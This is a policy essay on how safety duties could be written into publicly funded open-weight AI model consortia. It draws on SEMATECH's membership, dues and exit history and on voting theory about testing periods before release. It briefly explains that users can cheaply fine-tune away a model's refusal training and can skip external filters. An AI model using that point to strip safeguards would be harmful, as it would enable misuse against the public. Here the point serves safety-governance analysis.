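# How safety obligations could be built into a publicly funded open-weight model consortium

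## Publicly funded open-weight consortia and why a release cannot be undone

A publicly funded open-weight model consortium is a group of organisations, usually companies, universities and research laboratories, that trains a large AI model partly with public money and then lets anyone download it. Projects of roughly this kind exist in the European Union, the United States and Switzerland. Most are new, and several have not yet produced a model.

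A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Engineers also call them parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model or alter it by training it further. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the developer publishes anything else. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and documentation. The press tends to call both "open source", which Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) consider misleading in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, because source code gave programmers the full instructions for a program, while weights are only the finished product. A researcher who has only the weights can observe how a model behaves but cannot check what it learned from.

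A consortium is an arrangement in which separate organisations pool money, staff or computing for a joint project under an agreed contract. Members may be competitors that work together on pre-competitive research, whose results they share and then compete in applying. For example, two chipmakers might jointly study a manufacturing method and then sell rival chips. In AI, the shared result is a general model, and each member builds its own products on top. How much the model matters for safety depends partly on how close it comes to the frontier, the highest capability available at the time. Because the frontier keeps advancing, a model can be at the frontier when its developers plan it and well behind when they finish.

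### Why a release is final

A company that offers a model as an online service keeps the weights on its own computers. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the company can block particular users, add a filter, retrain the model or switch it off, and a government can force it to do so. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were available again on July 1 (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026).

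No such order would work on a model that thousands of strangers have already copied. The developer could take the file off its website, but the copies would remain, and people could keep sharing them. Licences don't help much either. Tan and colleagues mention that Meta's licence for its Llama models is explicitly revocable, but revoking it would stop only users who care whether they have a licence.

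The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model, because someone who runs it on their own machine sends nothing back. *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026) reports that the researchers who built the Swiss model Apertus first got direct feedback from real-world use in September 2026, when the Swiss technology company Proton put version 1.5 into its own AI assistant.

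This privacy is the main attraction for many customers. *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year* (Marchandon, Reuters, June 2026) reports that Italy and Czechia restrict remote use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek but allow organisations to host the same models locally. Local hosting keeps a ministry's documents hidden from the developer, but it also hides a criminal's requests, and there is no way to give the ministry this privacy without giving it to the criminal.

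Users can also retrain the model. Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests late in training, using examples of refusals to make small changes to its weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can reverse those changes by training the model further on examples of the opposite behaviour, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training. Filters that sit outside the model and screen its answers are even easier to remove, since the user can choose not to install them. Funders cannot easily forbid this retraining, called fine-tuning, because people use the same technique to adapt a general model to chemistry or to Finnish, which is much of what the funders are paying for.

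A consortium therefore has to do nearly all of its safety work before publication. If someone discovers a flaw a month later, the developers can publish a corrected version, but people who want to exploit the flaw will keep the old one. Testers also have to allow for later improvements, since others will keep building better tools around the model and may get more out of it than its developers could. Tan and colleagues argue that some important safety decisions come even earlier, when developers choose the training data, so much of what could have made the model safer is already fixed by the time of release. They also think open models are often less safe than closed ones because underfunded groups cannot sustain years of adversarial testing and monitoring.

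Publishing a harmful model is a worse mistake than holding back a harmless one, because the consortium can release the harmless model a month later, having lost a month of its benefits, but can never take back the harmful one. A release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. A model well behind those already on the internet may add almost none, so not every release is reckless. Someone has to assess marginal risk before each model is published, because the decision to publish is final.

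### Why governments pay for open models

The case for openness is a serious one, and it has several parts that don't depend on publication to the same degree.

Scientists want models they can examine directly. When researchers study a closed model through a company's interface, the company may monitor their use or revoke their access, and Tan and colleagues add that researchers often can't tell whether they are testing the same version the public gets. These problems affect safety research as much as any other kind. Competition is another reason to want open models, because a start-up that builds on a rival's hosted model depends on the rival's prices and terms. OpenAI's terms, for instance, prohibit using its models' outputs to develop competing models.

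European governments talk most about independence. At a Paris summit in December 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and that Europe should invest where dependency is riskiest (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*). The withdrawal of Anthropic's models had already provided an example of this risk. Some supporters also argue that open models can improve security, because a hospital or a power company could use one to look for flaws in its own software without sending the code abroad. Attackers can download the same model, so this argument holds only where defenders repair flaws faster than attackers find them.

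Independence is the weakest of these reasons for publishing weights, because a government that keeps a copy on its own supercomputer is independent whether or not anyone else has the weights. Much research could be done under structured access, in which vetted people use or study a model without its weights becoming public, provided that someone other than a competitor controls the access. Competition is the strongest reason, because the aim is to let a small company build on the model without asking permission.

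The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert makes a financial case for a consortium in *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* (Interconnects, April 2026). He argues that training a relevant model is coming to cost billions of dollars rather than millions, and that the better the model, the more money its owner gives up by giving it away. He therefore expects companies to keep releasing small, adaptable models while fewer release their best. He sees signs of this in Meta's shift away from Llama and in senior departures from Alibaba's Qwen team and from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle. He also expects the Chinese start-ups Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai to run into financial trouble if they keep publishing their strongest work. More businesses are coming to rely on open models but can't afford to train their own, and he reasons that they would gladly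 pay a tenth or a fiftieth of the cost. In return they could get early access and influence what gets built, including the sizes of the models.

Octave Klaba, who runs the French cloud company OVHcloud, told Reuters that falling costs were opening a "second wave" of model builders. Uljan Sharka, the head of the Italian company Domyn, agreed, adding that training a frontier model takes far less computing than serving hundreds of millions of users. Both men have models to promote, but their view is compatible with Lambert's, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability can fall every year while the cost of reaching the frontier rises. If so, only those who insist on being near the frontier need a consortium.

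Lambert's own instinct is that such a consortium will fail, because training a model demands concentration and a single vision, while a consortium tries to please every possible user. He thinks economic pressure will bring one about anyway, but he offers no model to support that forecast.

There is a further difficulty that Lambert does not take up. Since the finished weights are free to all, a company can let the others pay and download the result. Suppose a model costs *C* and *n* members split the bill equally. Let *b* be what the model is worth to one company, *s* the extra value of steering the project and getting in early, and *p* the chance that the project collapses without that company. Joining makes sense only if

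*s* + *p* × *b* > *C* / *n*

With fifty members, *p* is small, so *s* has to justify nearly all of each member's contribution. A $2 billion model would cost each of them $40 million, which is a lot to pay for early access and a voice. This is the textbook reason for public money. Offering these benefits also affects safety, because members who have paid for influence will want to use it, and early access gives more people the weights before anyone has decided to publish them.

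### The projects under way

Earlier open models also had public support. The BigScience project trained its BLOOM model on the French public supercomputer Jean Zay, and Tan and colleagues list several later European models that used public machines. They say these efforts split the available computing so finely that none had enough for a frontier model. The newer projects are partly an attempt to fix that.

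Of these consortia, EUROPA has the most explicit ambition to build a frontier model. In February 2026 the European Commission and the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking opened a competition to fund a single project (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). EuroHPC pools money from the EU and participating countries for supercomputers, and has deployed twelve so far (EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, 2026). The competition rules called for at least 400 billion parameters, compliance with the EU's AI Act and open weights (Cineca, *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"*). On 19 June the Commission announced that the winner was EUROPA, a consortium led by Domyn, whose model will cover all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026).

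Domyn set up EUROPA with Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, the German research organisation. Sharka told Reuters that the model would be released within a year (by about June 2027) and would be fully open source and reproducible. Domyn, whose backers include the Abu Dhabi company G42 and several financial investors, would not disclose the funding. The public contribution is computing time. If *Europe Names Its Frontier AI Champion*, a blog post by the software vendor Pokee AI, is correct, this amounts to up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for one year.

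It is unclear whether EUROPA will reach the frontier. Marchandon cautions that size alone does not determine how capable a model is, and 400 billion parameters is no longer unusual, since Arcee AI, an American company that makes open models, already has a model that big. EUROPA has, however, made an unusually firm commitment to publish, and did so before there was any model to test.

The European Future AI Initiative is larger and vaguer. Seven countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) launched it with the Commission on 2 December 2026. According to the founding announcement, Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it will be a non-profit laboratory with more than €1 billion to start. Private partners, including the German company Schwarz Digits and the chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million of seed money over five years. The participating countries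 plan to add 100 million GPU hours a year, equivalent to running about 11,400 AI training chips day and night.

The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Its founders say they want to go beyond large language models and take on research too long-term for venture capital. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*, from March 2026, describes an apparent forerunner whose priorities included agents, robotics-like "physical AI" and world models (systems that learn to predict how their surroundings behave). The governments say the lab's work will be "based on open science", which could mean publishing every set of weights on completion, or publishing papers and withholding some weights. This is probably the most interesting of the European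 projects for anyone who wants to write safety obligations into a consortium, because so much of it does not exist yet.

The two American projects are aimed at science. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) launched its Genesis Open Models Initiative on 7 August 2026 to produce open-weight models for fields such as materials, fusion and biology. The first model, Genesis-Science-1, is a joint project with Arcee, the only partner listed on the programme's portal. Universities, laboratories and companies can offer data, tests and expertise, and the first deliveries were due in August and September. The portal also describes a review in five "gates", from scientific fit to final selection (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026). These gates apply to incoming material and are not release gates, which a model must pass before its weights are released.

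The other is Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science, or OMAI, which Ai2 leads with research teams from four universities. Peddie's *Allen Institute to lead $152 million NSF open AI model program* gives the five-year budget as $75 million from the National Science Foundation and $77 million in money and equipment from the chipmaker Nvidia. Ai2 plans to publish everything, including the training data, and expects the first major model about 18 months in. The budget comes to about $30 million a year, which is large for academic research but very small compared with the billions Lambert has in mind. OMAI will not be at the frontier of general capability, and Genesis-Science-1 isn't designed to be. However, a specialised biology model could raise serious questions even if its general capability were well below the frontier.

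OpenEuroLLM looks most like a consortium in the ordinary sense. It is led by Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague and Peter Sarlin, co-founder of the Finnish company Silo AI, according to ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley*. The EU helps to fund the project, whose models are to cover 35 languages. OpenEuroLLM lists a dozen universities and research organisations among its partners, along with companies such as Aleph Alpha and LightOn. The partners intend to be fully open, and their goals include more safety evaluation in European languages. They also plan to share intermediate results during training. If those results include partly trained weights, a safety check on the finished model would come after some weights had already been released, which cannot be undone.

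Apertus is the furthest along, since people are already using it. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Neither Apertus nor OpenEuroLLM is near the frontier.

The Nemotron Coalition, by contrast, gathers partners around Nvidia's open models. Lambert describes it as an attempt to fund the consortium idea from within one wealthy company. Nvidia has good reason to do this while open models help sell its chips, but Lambert can imagine it stopping if Nemotron competes too well with Nvidia's biggest customers, the chip business weakens, or the models become good enough to keep private. Having one funder does make safety decisions simpler, since Nvidia can adopt a strict release rule immediately, but it also means no partner can outvote Nvidia if it prefers a lax one.

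A true consortium has no such owner, and its members want different things. A chipmaker gains from every download, a start-up has investors and a launch date, and a university department has papers to publish. A government will have to answer for it if somebody uses the model in an attack. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has urged the planners of a European frontier lab to move away from consensus-based governance, which it associates with the failures of earlier European projects. That may well make a lab faster, but it leaves open who could stop a release. Members can also agree to relax any rule they wrote for themselves when a deadline approaches. The problem is how members with different appetites for risk can bind themselves to a stricter standard than the least cautious of them would choose.

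## Membership: who may join, what they pay and how they leave

A consortium has the most power over a company just before the company joins. Once it has joined, the company can threaten to leave and take its money and staff with it, so the rules on joining, paying and leaving determine how much pressure one unhappy member can put on the others. The best-studied case is SEMATECH (Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology), which American chipmakers founded in 1987. Its members were rivals sharing a public subsidy, and several left when the work no longer suited them, though they argued about research priorities rather than dangerous products.

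### SEMATECH's terms

In the 1980s Japanese chipmakers took over much of a market that American firms had led. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang trace the American response partly to Japan's joint research projects of the late 1970s, which people in both countries credited with much of Japan's success. In 1987 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that the decline of American chipmaking might threaten national security. The Defense Department then agreed to pay half of SEMATECH's budget of about $200 million a year.

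Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, list fourteen founding members of Sematech, including IBM, Intel, AT&T and Texas Instruments. Each owed 1% of its annual semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A firm with $500 million in sales would have paid $5 million. The minimum and maximum favoured large firms, since a firm with $20 million in sales would have paid 5% of them and a firm with $5 billion only 0.3%.

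Members also lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff, who stayed at its site in Austin, Texas, for six to thirty months. Several executives later said that technology had spread most easily through this personal contact.

SEMATECH admitted only American-owned firms. Irwin and Klenow report that it turned down Hitachi's American subsidiary in 1988, while Flamm and Wang say it refused NEC, which had a factory in the United States, that year. SEMATECH did not sell chips, and its members were free to do any research they liked on their own.

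SEMATECH's reason for capping dues was to stop its largest members from dominating, according to *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for Congress. Each company also had one vote on the board. A company that joined late owed "back dues" for every year since the founding, so that nobody would gain by waiting to see whether the project succeeded. By 1992 the board had agreed in principle to drop this rule, but no serious applicant had come forward.

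Small firms mostly stayed out of SEMATECH. For GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), auditors interviewed executives at ten chipmakers that had not joined, and most said they could not afford $1 million a year. GAO suggested an "associate" programme that would open part of the work to smaller companies. It also reported a warning from the president of VLSI Research, which tracked the industry, that the consortium would have a free-rider problem if outsiders got as much as members did.

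A later American chip consortium, the National Semiconductor Technology Center, had membership tiers from the start. Natcast's *NSTC Membership Fees* (2024) separates core members from affiliates and ties a chip company's fee to its revenue. Universities with large federal research budgets were to pay $16,500 in 2025, rising to $50,000 in 2027. Organisations that SEMATECH's minimum would have kept out could join at these lower fees.

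### Why three members left

SEMATECH's founders planned to spend more than 80% of the budget in-house, mostly on a factory where members would develop better manufacturing methods together. In 1989 an internal study found that members expected to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. SEMATECH feared that these suppliers would fail and shifted spending towards them. Spending on projects with equipment makers rose from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million of a $233 million budget in 1991.

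This may well have been the right decision for the industry, but some members had joined for a different purpose. LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced in January 1992 that they were leaving. Irwin and Klenow report that Harris followed a year later, while Flamm and Wang date all three departures to 1992. All three companies complained that SEMATECH had shifted from developing chip processes to giving money to equipment companies. Harris and LSI Logic also told GAO that they had not received the returns they expected. Six other members said they were at least breaking even, and Intel believed it had saved $200–300 million from annual investments of about $17 million.

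Any firm could leave SEMATECH after two years' notice, which gave the consortium time to adjust its budget. Press reports in early 1994 said that AT&T had given notice to keep open the option of leaving. Some departures have nothing to do with the rules. Semiconductor Digest reports that Samsung and LG left SEMATECH's international programme for larger silicon wafers because they were in financial difficulty. Split evenly, the international budget came to a little over $5 million per member.

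Members' statements about money do not always predict what they will do. In 1992 GAO asked SEMATECH's members whether they would make up the difference if the government cut its yearly contribution from $100 million to $80 million. Ten of the twelve said or implied that they would not. But when federal funding ended by mutual agreement in fiscal 1996, the members carried on and, according to Flamm and Wang, paid more than they had before.

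A refusal to pay is partly a bargaining position, so a consortium that weakens a safety rule whenever a member threatens to leave will often do so for members who would have stayed anyway. But it can't know in advance which threats are real, and LSI Logic, Micron and Harris did leave Sematech.

Taxpayers also covered a small part of the companies' half of SEMATECH's funding. A later GAO survey found that five members had included a total of at least $3.7 million of SEMATECH costs in the overheads they charged to federal contracts between 1987 and 1991. That sum is small compared with $100 million a year.

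### Did membership change how much research companies did?

Irwin and Klenow compare two explanations of SEMATECH's purpose. Companies tend to underinvest in research that also helps their rivals, so members might have used the consortium to commit one another to doing more of it, in which case their total research spending should rise. Alternatively, they might have been doing much the same research separately and used the consortium to do it once and share the results, in which case their total spending should fall.

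Their model makes the second prediction precise. A member's effective research, *RE*, is

*RE* = *RI* + (1 + *λ*) × *θ* × *RS*

where *RI* is what the company spends on its own research, *RS* is what all members together pay into the consortium, and *λ* is the subsidy per dollar of dues (1 if the government matches them). The last term, *θ*, measures how useful a dollar of consortium research is to the company compared with a dollar of its own. With fourteen equal members that each pay 1% of sales, the consortium's research is worth 2 × *θ* × 14 × 1%, or 28*θ*% of sales, to each member. A company that wants no more effective research than before can cut its own by that amount. Its total spending, dues included, then falls by (28*θ* − 1)% of sales.

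To test this, Irwin and Klenow used financial data for 1970 to 1993 on 71 American semiconductor firms, six of which were SEMATECH members for at least part of that period. Average research spending at the member firms rose from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, but at non-members it rose much more, from 7.4% to 11.3%. After the economists adjusted for the year, the firm's age, its usual level of research and its spending the year before, membership appeared to lower research spending by between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points of sales, depending on the method and the period. Their rough middle figure of 1.4 points came to about $300 million in 1991, or 9% of the industry's research spending.

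Putting 1.4 into the formula gives a *θ* of about 0.09. Each dollar of SEMATECH research would then have replaced about nine cents of spending at each member, or $1.20 across all fourteen. Irwin and Klenow concluded that sharing explained the results better than commitment did, and that sharing gave no reason for a subsidy, because companies would gain from it without one.

Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the results. One published estimate was a fall of about one percentage point, but when they reran it, they got a hundredth of a point. Twelve of the 71 firms were not directly involved in making semiconductors. Adding 46 firms and five more years of data did not settle the question, because the margins of error stayed large and the estimates varied from one version of the analysis to the next.

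They also reject the inference about subsidies. A joint project can make a company's own research more worthwhile, so sharing might raise spending. The public can also gain more from an invention than its owner does, even if no rival copies it. Their own results do suggest that members spent somewhat less, but they put little trust in those results. They are certain only that a substantial share of the members found SEMATECH worth paying for without a subsidy.

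The $300 million figure is therefore unreliable. A modest fall is still plausible, and it suggests that members of an AI consortium might rely on its safety tests instead of running their own. A model that several companies would have checked separately would then get a single check. Although doing the same research fourteen times is mostly wasteful, repeating a safety test is useful because a second team may find what the first one missed. A consortium should pay at least two members, or outside groups, to test each model independently.

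### Other ways of choosing members

The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), which American computer and chip companies set up in the early 1980s, let members choose which research programmes to pay for and share in. This suits companies with different interests, and it might have kept Harris and LSI Logic happier. But it would be a poor way to fund safety, since each member would prefer the others to pay for testing. A consortium that copied MCC would have to include testing in the basic fee.

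Japan's trade ministry picked five large electronics companies for the VLSI project of 1976 to 1980, which aimed to fit far more circuits on a chip. A government that selects members can keep out a careless company before it does any damage, but it can also admit a careless company that is politically important.

EUV LLC is the best precedent for conditions on entry. Intel and other American chipmakers formed it in 1997 to develop chipmaking with extreme ultraviolet light at US national laboratories, and foreign firms needed the government's approval to join. The Dutch toolmaker ASML joined after promising to do some research and manufacturing in the United States and to buy American components. It accepted these terms because it badly wanted the laboratories' technology. An open-weight consortium has less to bargain with, since it plans to give its main product to everyone. It can still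 attach conditions to what it doesn't give away, such as computing time, early access and a say in the design.

In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2000), Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara studied a large number of Japanese government-sponsored consortia by counting members' patents in the relevant technology before, during and after each project. The consortia did better when members had more to learn from one another and when they concentrated on basic research. They did somewhat worse when members competed in the same product markets. Patent counts don't measure safety, but the finding is a reason not to fill an AI consortium with makers of rival chatbots, who would also be under the most pressure to release early. A mix of, say, a chipmaker, a hospital group and several universities would have more to teach one another and less reason to rush a release.

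### What two current proposals ask of members

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI governance initiative, proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with plenty of AI talent and computing but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. Members could contribute money, computing, data or people, and their access and licensing rights could grow with their contributions. Participants would range from founding members to research partners. The founders would decide whether to publish the weights, though the blueprint assumes for illustration that they would license the models instead.

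The blueprint includes a commitment to responsible development, partly to attract researchers who are uneasy about secretive companies, but doesn't turn it into specific duties that members would accept on joining. If access depends on contribution, the largest contributor gets the most access however well it looks after what it receives.

Abecassis and colleagues argue in a note at the end of the blueprint that a single country can easily restrict technology, whereas members with differing interests would find it harder to keep withholding it from everyone else. They count this as a benefit because it spreads the gains more widely, but it would be a serious drawback if the partnership needed to hold back a dangerous model.

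*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Public AI Company" modelled on Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments created to compete with Boeing. Each country would name at least one national entity, which could be a company such as Mistral, a public laboratory such as Spain's BSC, or a regional coalition. Each entity would need top-level political support and frontier ability in at least one part of the work. The paper recommends starting with four laboratories rather than twenty and avoiding permanent national quotas. Both measures would also help safety, because a small group is easier to supervise and a member without a guaranteed place is easier to remove.

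This proposal mentions safety audits only in an appendix on running a national entity as a regulated public utility, which would be optional for each country. There, Tan and colleagues suggest independent audits of robustness, bias and misuse risk, funded by a small charge on revenue. They also suggest that a regulator might make some of a utility's new investments conditional on "open-weights releases or independent audits". Open weights can't be recalled once published, so an audit has to come before publication and can't be an alternative to it.

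Neither proposal would stop a founding government from adding stricter terms. But both describe who can join and what members get in more detail than what members must do to keep others safe, and a founder could easily sign up without noticing the gap in safety obligations.

### A safety duty on entry

Before joining, each member should have to accept minimum safety requirements that members may exceed but cannot vote to lower. At the least, a member would promise not to publish or pass on any weights, including partly trained ones, before the consortium has approved their release. It would also have to report security breaches and dangerous test results promptly, and let the consortium's testers examine any product it builds on an unreleased model.

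The departures from SEMATECH suggest putting the strict terms in the first contract. The companies that left in 1992 and 1993 objected to a change made after they had joined, and a member that has already spent millions will see a new safety rule much the same way. Because the tests have to change as models improve, the contract should also say who may update them and how, so that a harder test two years later is part of the original deal.

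The duty also has to be affordable. In the earlier example of a $2 billion model with fifty members, each company owed $40 million. Let *d* be what the safety duty costs one member. If the government pays half the bill, joining makes sense when

*s* + *p* × *b* > *C* / (2*n*) + *d*

The other letters mean the same as in the earlier formula, so the left side is still what a company gains by joining. The company's share of the bill falls to $20 million, so the duty could cost it another $20 million before it was worse off than in an unsubsidised consortium with no safety duty. Public money can therefore offset the cost of a demanding safety duty, but the duty should be in the membership contract as well as in the grant, because an AI consortium might outlive its subsidy, as SEMATECH did.

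A duty with a fixed cost would also repeat the mistake of the $1 million minimum, because a security review costs a start-up nearly as much as it costs a large company. The consortium could instead pay for reviews from dues that rise with members' revenue.

SEMATECH's cap on dues is worth copying. No company owed more than $15 million out of roughly $200 million, so the project could survive any one member leaving. A consortium that depends on one member for most of its chips or cash will struggle to enforce anything against that member, whatever the terms of the contract.

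### Tiers based on access

Membership tiers are usually based on how much members pay. For safety, it makes more sense to base them on how much access members have to the unreleased weights, with heavier duties for those with more access. A simple version might have three tiers.

| Tier | Contribution | Access before release | Main safety duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Staff and dues | Work on the weights, on machines the consortium controls | Staff vetting, security reviews, incident reports |
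| Funders | Dues that rise with revenue | Use of a hosted model, with no copy of the weights | Safeguards on use, reports of dangerous behaviour |
| Associates | A small fee, data or expertise | Research results, and hosted use for vetted researchers | Confidentiality, reports of flaws |

Under this arrangement, a company could be the largest funder and never hold the weights. Some companies would dislike that, but SEMATECH's experience suggests they would still get much of what they wanted. Its members valued the time their engineers spent in Austin, and engineers can bring back useful knowledge without bringing back a model. Most members also stayed after SEMATECH reduced their head start on new equipment in 1991. Long secondments are harder for small firms, and some told researchers they could not spare their best engineers for a year. Associates would therefore need to be able to work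 remotely.

Engineers who can use the weights only on shared machines will work more slowly, because they will have to wait for computing time and will not be able to try things as freely as they could on their own machines. For a model far behind the frontier, the rule may not be worth the delay, and the consortium could relax it after checking that the marginal risk is low.

### Expulsion and the copy left behind

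Research consortia tend to make leaving easy. Si2's *DTMC DFMC Agreement* (2017), a membership contract for a chip-design project, lets a company resign at any time by written notice, effective the day the notice arrives. The company remains bound by its confidentiality and licence obligations and still owes any unpaid dues. Si2 may end the agreement on sixty days' notice, but only if it does the same to all other members, which protects a company from being singled out arbitrarily. A safety rule needs a separate clause that lets the consortium expel a single member for breaches the contract lists in advance.

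Expulsion is a weak penalty in an open-weight project because the expelled company can still download the finished model, like everyone else. It may also free the company from duties the consortium wants to keep in force. The consortium also loses the company's dues, which the other members may be unwilling to replace. In 1992, ten of SEMATECH's twelve members were unwilling to do so. Suspension is better because the consortium cuts off the member's access the same day, while its dues and safety duties continue. Since the other members have a financial reason to overlook violations, someone who doesn't depend on the dues should decide whether to suspend a member.

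A member that leaves with a copy of an unreleased model is a harder problem. With the full set of weights, it has the finished product and can run the model, sell access to it or put it on the internet. An engineer who left SEMATECH took home only some know-how, which competitors would soon have improved on.

SEMATECH required members to give two years' notice before leaving. If an AI consortium copied that rule unchanged, a company that had already decided to leave would keep its access for two more years. Access to weights should instead end on the day a member gives notice, even if its payments continue.

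A contract can also require the member to delete its copies, and that duty can outlast membership, as Si2's confidentiality terms do. But nobody can prove that no copy remains, and it may be hard to show who leaked a model that later appears online. A company in financial trouble, as Samsung and LG were, might be unable to pay damages. Another company can also buy a member, and the weights with it, without the member leaving the consortium. AT&T bought NCR while both belonged to SEMATECH, and Tan and colleagues point to the chipmaker AMD's purchase of Finland's Silo AI, which had used publicly funded supercomputers. The contract should treat a change of owner as a new application to join. Above all, the consortium should avoid handing out copies.

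Members will be most tempted to keep a copy when the consortium decides not to release a model. They will have paid for years and received nothing they can download, and any copy they keep will be of a model that somebody considered too dangerous to publish. The consortium could make such a decision easier to accept by promising from the start that, if it withholds the weights, members may still use the model through a monitored service for purposes the testers consider safe.

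Members with private use of a strong model might come to prefer withholding it, and a publicly funded project would then serve its members instead of the public. Offering outside researchers and public bodies the same monitored access would reduce that danger, though it would not give start-ups the freedom to build that open weights are meant to provide. Letting members use a withheld model is still better than a rule under which they lose their whole investment whenever a release is refused, because hardly any of them would ever support a refusal under that rule.

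## Voting rules and the pull towards the weakest standard

Consortium members have to make joint decisions, such as how long to test a model before publishing it. The same group can end up with a strict rule or a weak one, depending on how it votes and what happens if it can't agree. Political scientists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in treaties on fishing and pollution, where some governments want to do much less than others.

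### The law of the least ambitious programme

In a 1980 book on fisheries in the North-East Atlantic, the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal observed that a measure needing everyone's agreement will go no further than the least willing party will accept. This became known as the law of the least ambitious programme. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) mentions a German general who had noticed the same thing at NATO and compared it to a convoy sailing at the speed of its slowest ship.

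The law holds only if every party must consent, each cares only about its own gains and losses, and all judge the measure by itself rather than as part of a wider bargain. Underdal accepted that arguments, payments or political pressure can sometimes move a reluctant party. In 1998 he added that a party has a real veto only if the others can't do without it. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, came into force even though the United States had rejected it.

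The law also assumes that each party will act on its own if the talks fail. The outcome without an agreement is called the reversion point, and in many organisations it is the existing rules. A veto can then protect a strict rule as easily as block one. Hovi and Sprinz cite the UN sanctions on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members could have vetoed the sanctions. Once they were in force, lifting them took nine of the fifteen votes and no veto, so any one of the five could keep them in place.

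Unanimity is more common in practice than on paper. Hovi and Sprinz reprint figures from a database of environmental agreements in which unanimity or consensus made up 47% of the formal decision rules but 79% of the rules governments actually used. Qualified majority voting, which requires more than a bare majority, made up 22% of the formal rules but 8% of those used, so governments evidently prefer not to outvote one another even when they have the right to.

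*Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) attributes the popularity of unanimity to the lack of an outside body that can make sovereign countries obey decisions they opposed. A research consortium is in a better position because its members sign a contract that a court can enforce. But a court can't make an outvoted member stay enthusiastic, and that member can still leave.

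### Five members and one model

A hypothetical consortium of a start-up, a chipmaker, a software company, a university and a public laboratory has finished training a model. The start-up wants 2 weeks of testing before release, the chipmaker 4, the software company 6, the university 10 and the public laboratory 16. The further a plan is from a member's preferred length, the less that member likes it.

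Suppose all five must agree, and the model is released untested if they don't. A consortium could end up with this rule by accident if its grant fixes a publication date and its contract doesn't mention tests. The start-up can then reject anything longer than 2 weeks, because the other four would rather have 2 weeks of tests than none. They therefore settle on 2 weeks, as Underdal's law predicts.

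The others might get slightly longer tests by controlling the order of voting. Suppose the proposals are for 2 and 3 weeks of tests. If the group votes on 3 weeks first, the start-up rejects it, knowing that the others will then settle for 2. If the group votes on 2 weeks first, the public laboratory can reject it, because the start-up would then accept 3 weeks rather than have the model released untested. But no voting order will produce more than 4 weeks of tests, since the start-up would prefer no tests to anything longer.

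Under majority voting the result is 6 weeks, the preference of the member in the middle, because three members prefer 6 to anything shorter and three prefer it to anything longer. This is much better than 2, but it depends on who the members are. If two more start-ups joined and also wanted 2 weeks, the middle preference would drop to 4 without anyone changing their mind. If votes were weighted by contribution and the chipmaker paid more than half the bill, the result would also be 4.

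Now suppose that all five must agree and that nobody may release the model until they do. Without threatening anyone, the public laboratory can keep testing and withhold its consent until it is satisfied in week 16. The result is 16 weeks instead of 2, with the same members and voting rule, because the reversion point has changed.

This works only if the consortium actually controls the model. If the start-up has its own copy of the weights, it can publish them whenever it likes, so the default outcome if members can't agree is an untested release, whatever the contract says.

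### How the threat to leave weakens a veto

The public laboratory can insist on 16 weeks only if the other members put up with it. Let *t* be the number of weeks a member wants, *w* what each further week costs it, and *v* what its membership is worth. It will stay as long as the testing period *T* satisfies

*T* ≤ *t* + *v* / *w*

If membership is worth $20 million to each member and each unwanted week of testing costs $2 million, a member will tolerate 10 weeks more than it wants. The start-up will leave if testing takes longer than 12 weeks, and the chipmaker will leave if it takes longer than 14. The software company will barely accept 16.

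If the project can't survive without the start-up, the laboratory can get only 12 weeks. If the others could replace the start-up but not the chipmaker, the laboratory can get 14. It can get the full 16 only if the consortium can do without both. Underdal later made this point about indispensable parties, and it is another reason to copy SEMATECH's cap on dues.

The consortium could also pay the impatient members to wait. A sixteen-week wait would cost the start-up $28 million, which is $8 million more than its membership is worth, and the chipmaker $24 million, which is $4 million more than its membership is worth. An extra $12 million, perhaps in computing time, would therefore keep both in. Governments do make such deals. Hovi and Sprinz describe how, in the 1980s, other European countries compensated Britain's allies in opposing a directive on pollution from large power plants, until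 Britain stood alone and gave in. But paying members to wait would give every member a reason to exaggerate its impatience.

### What a safety floor changes

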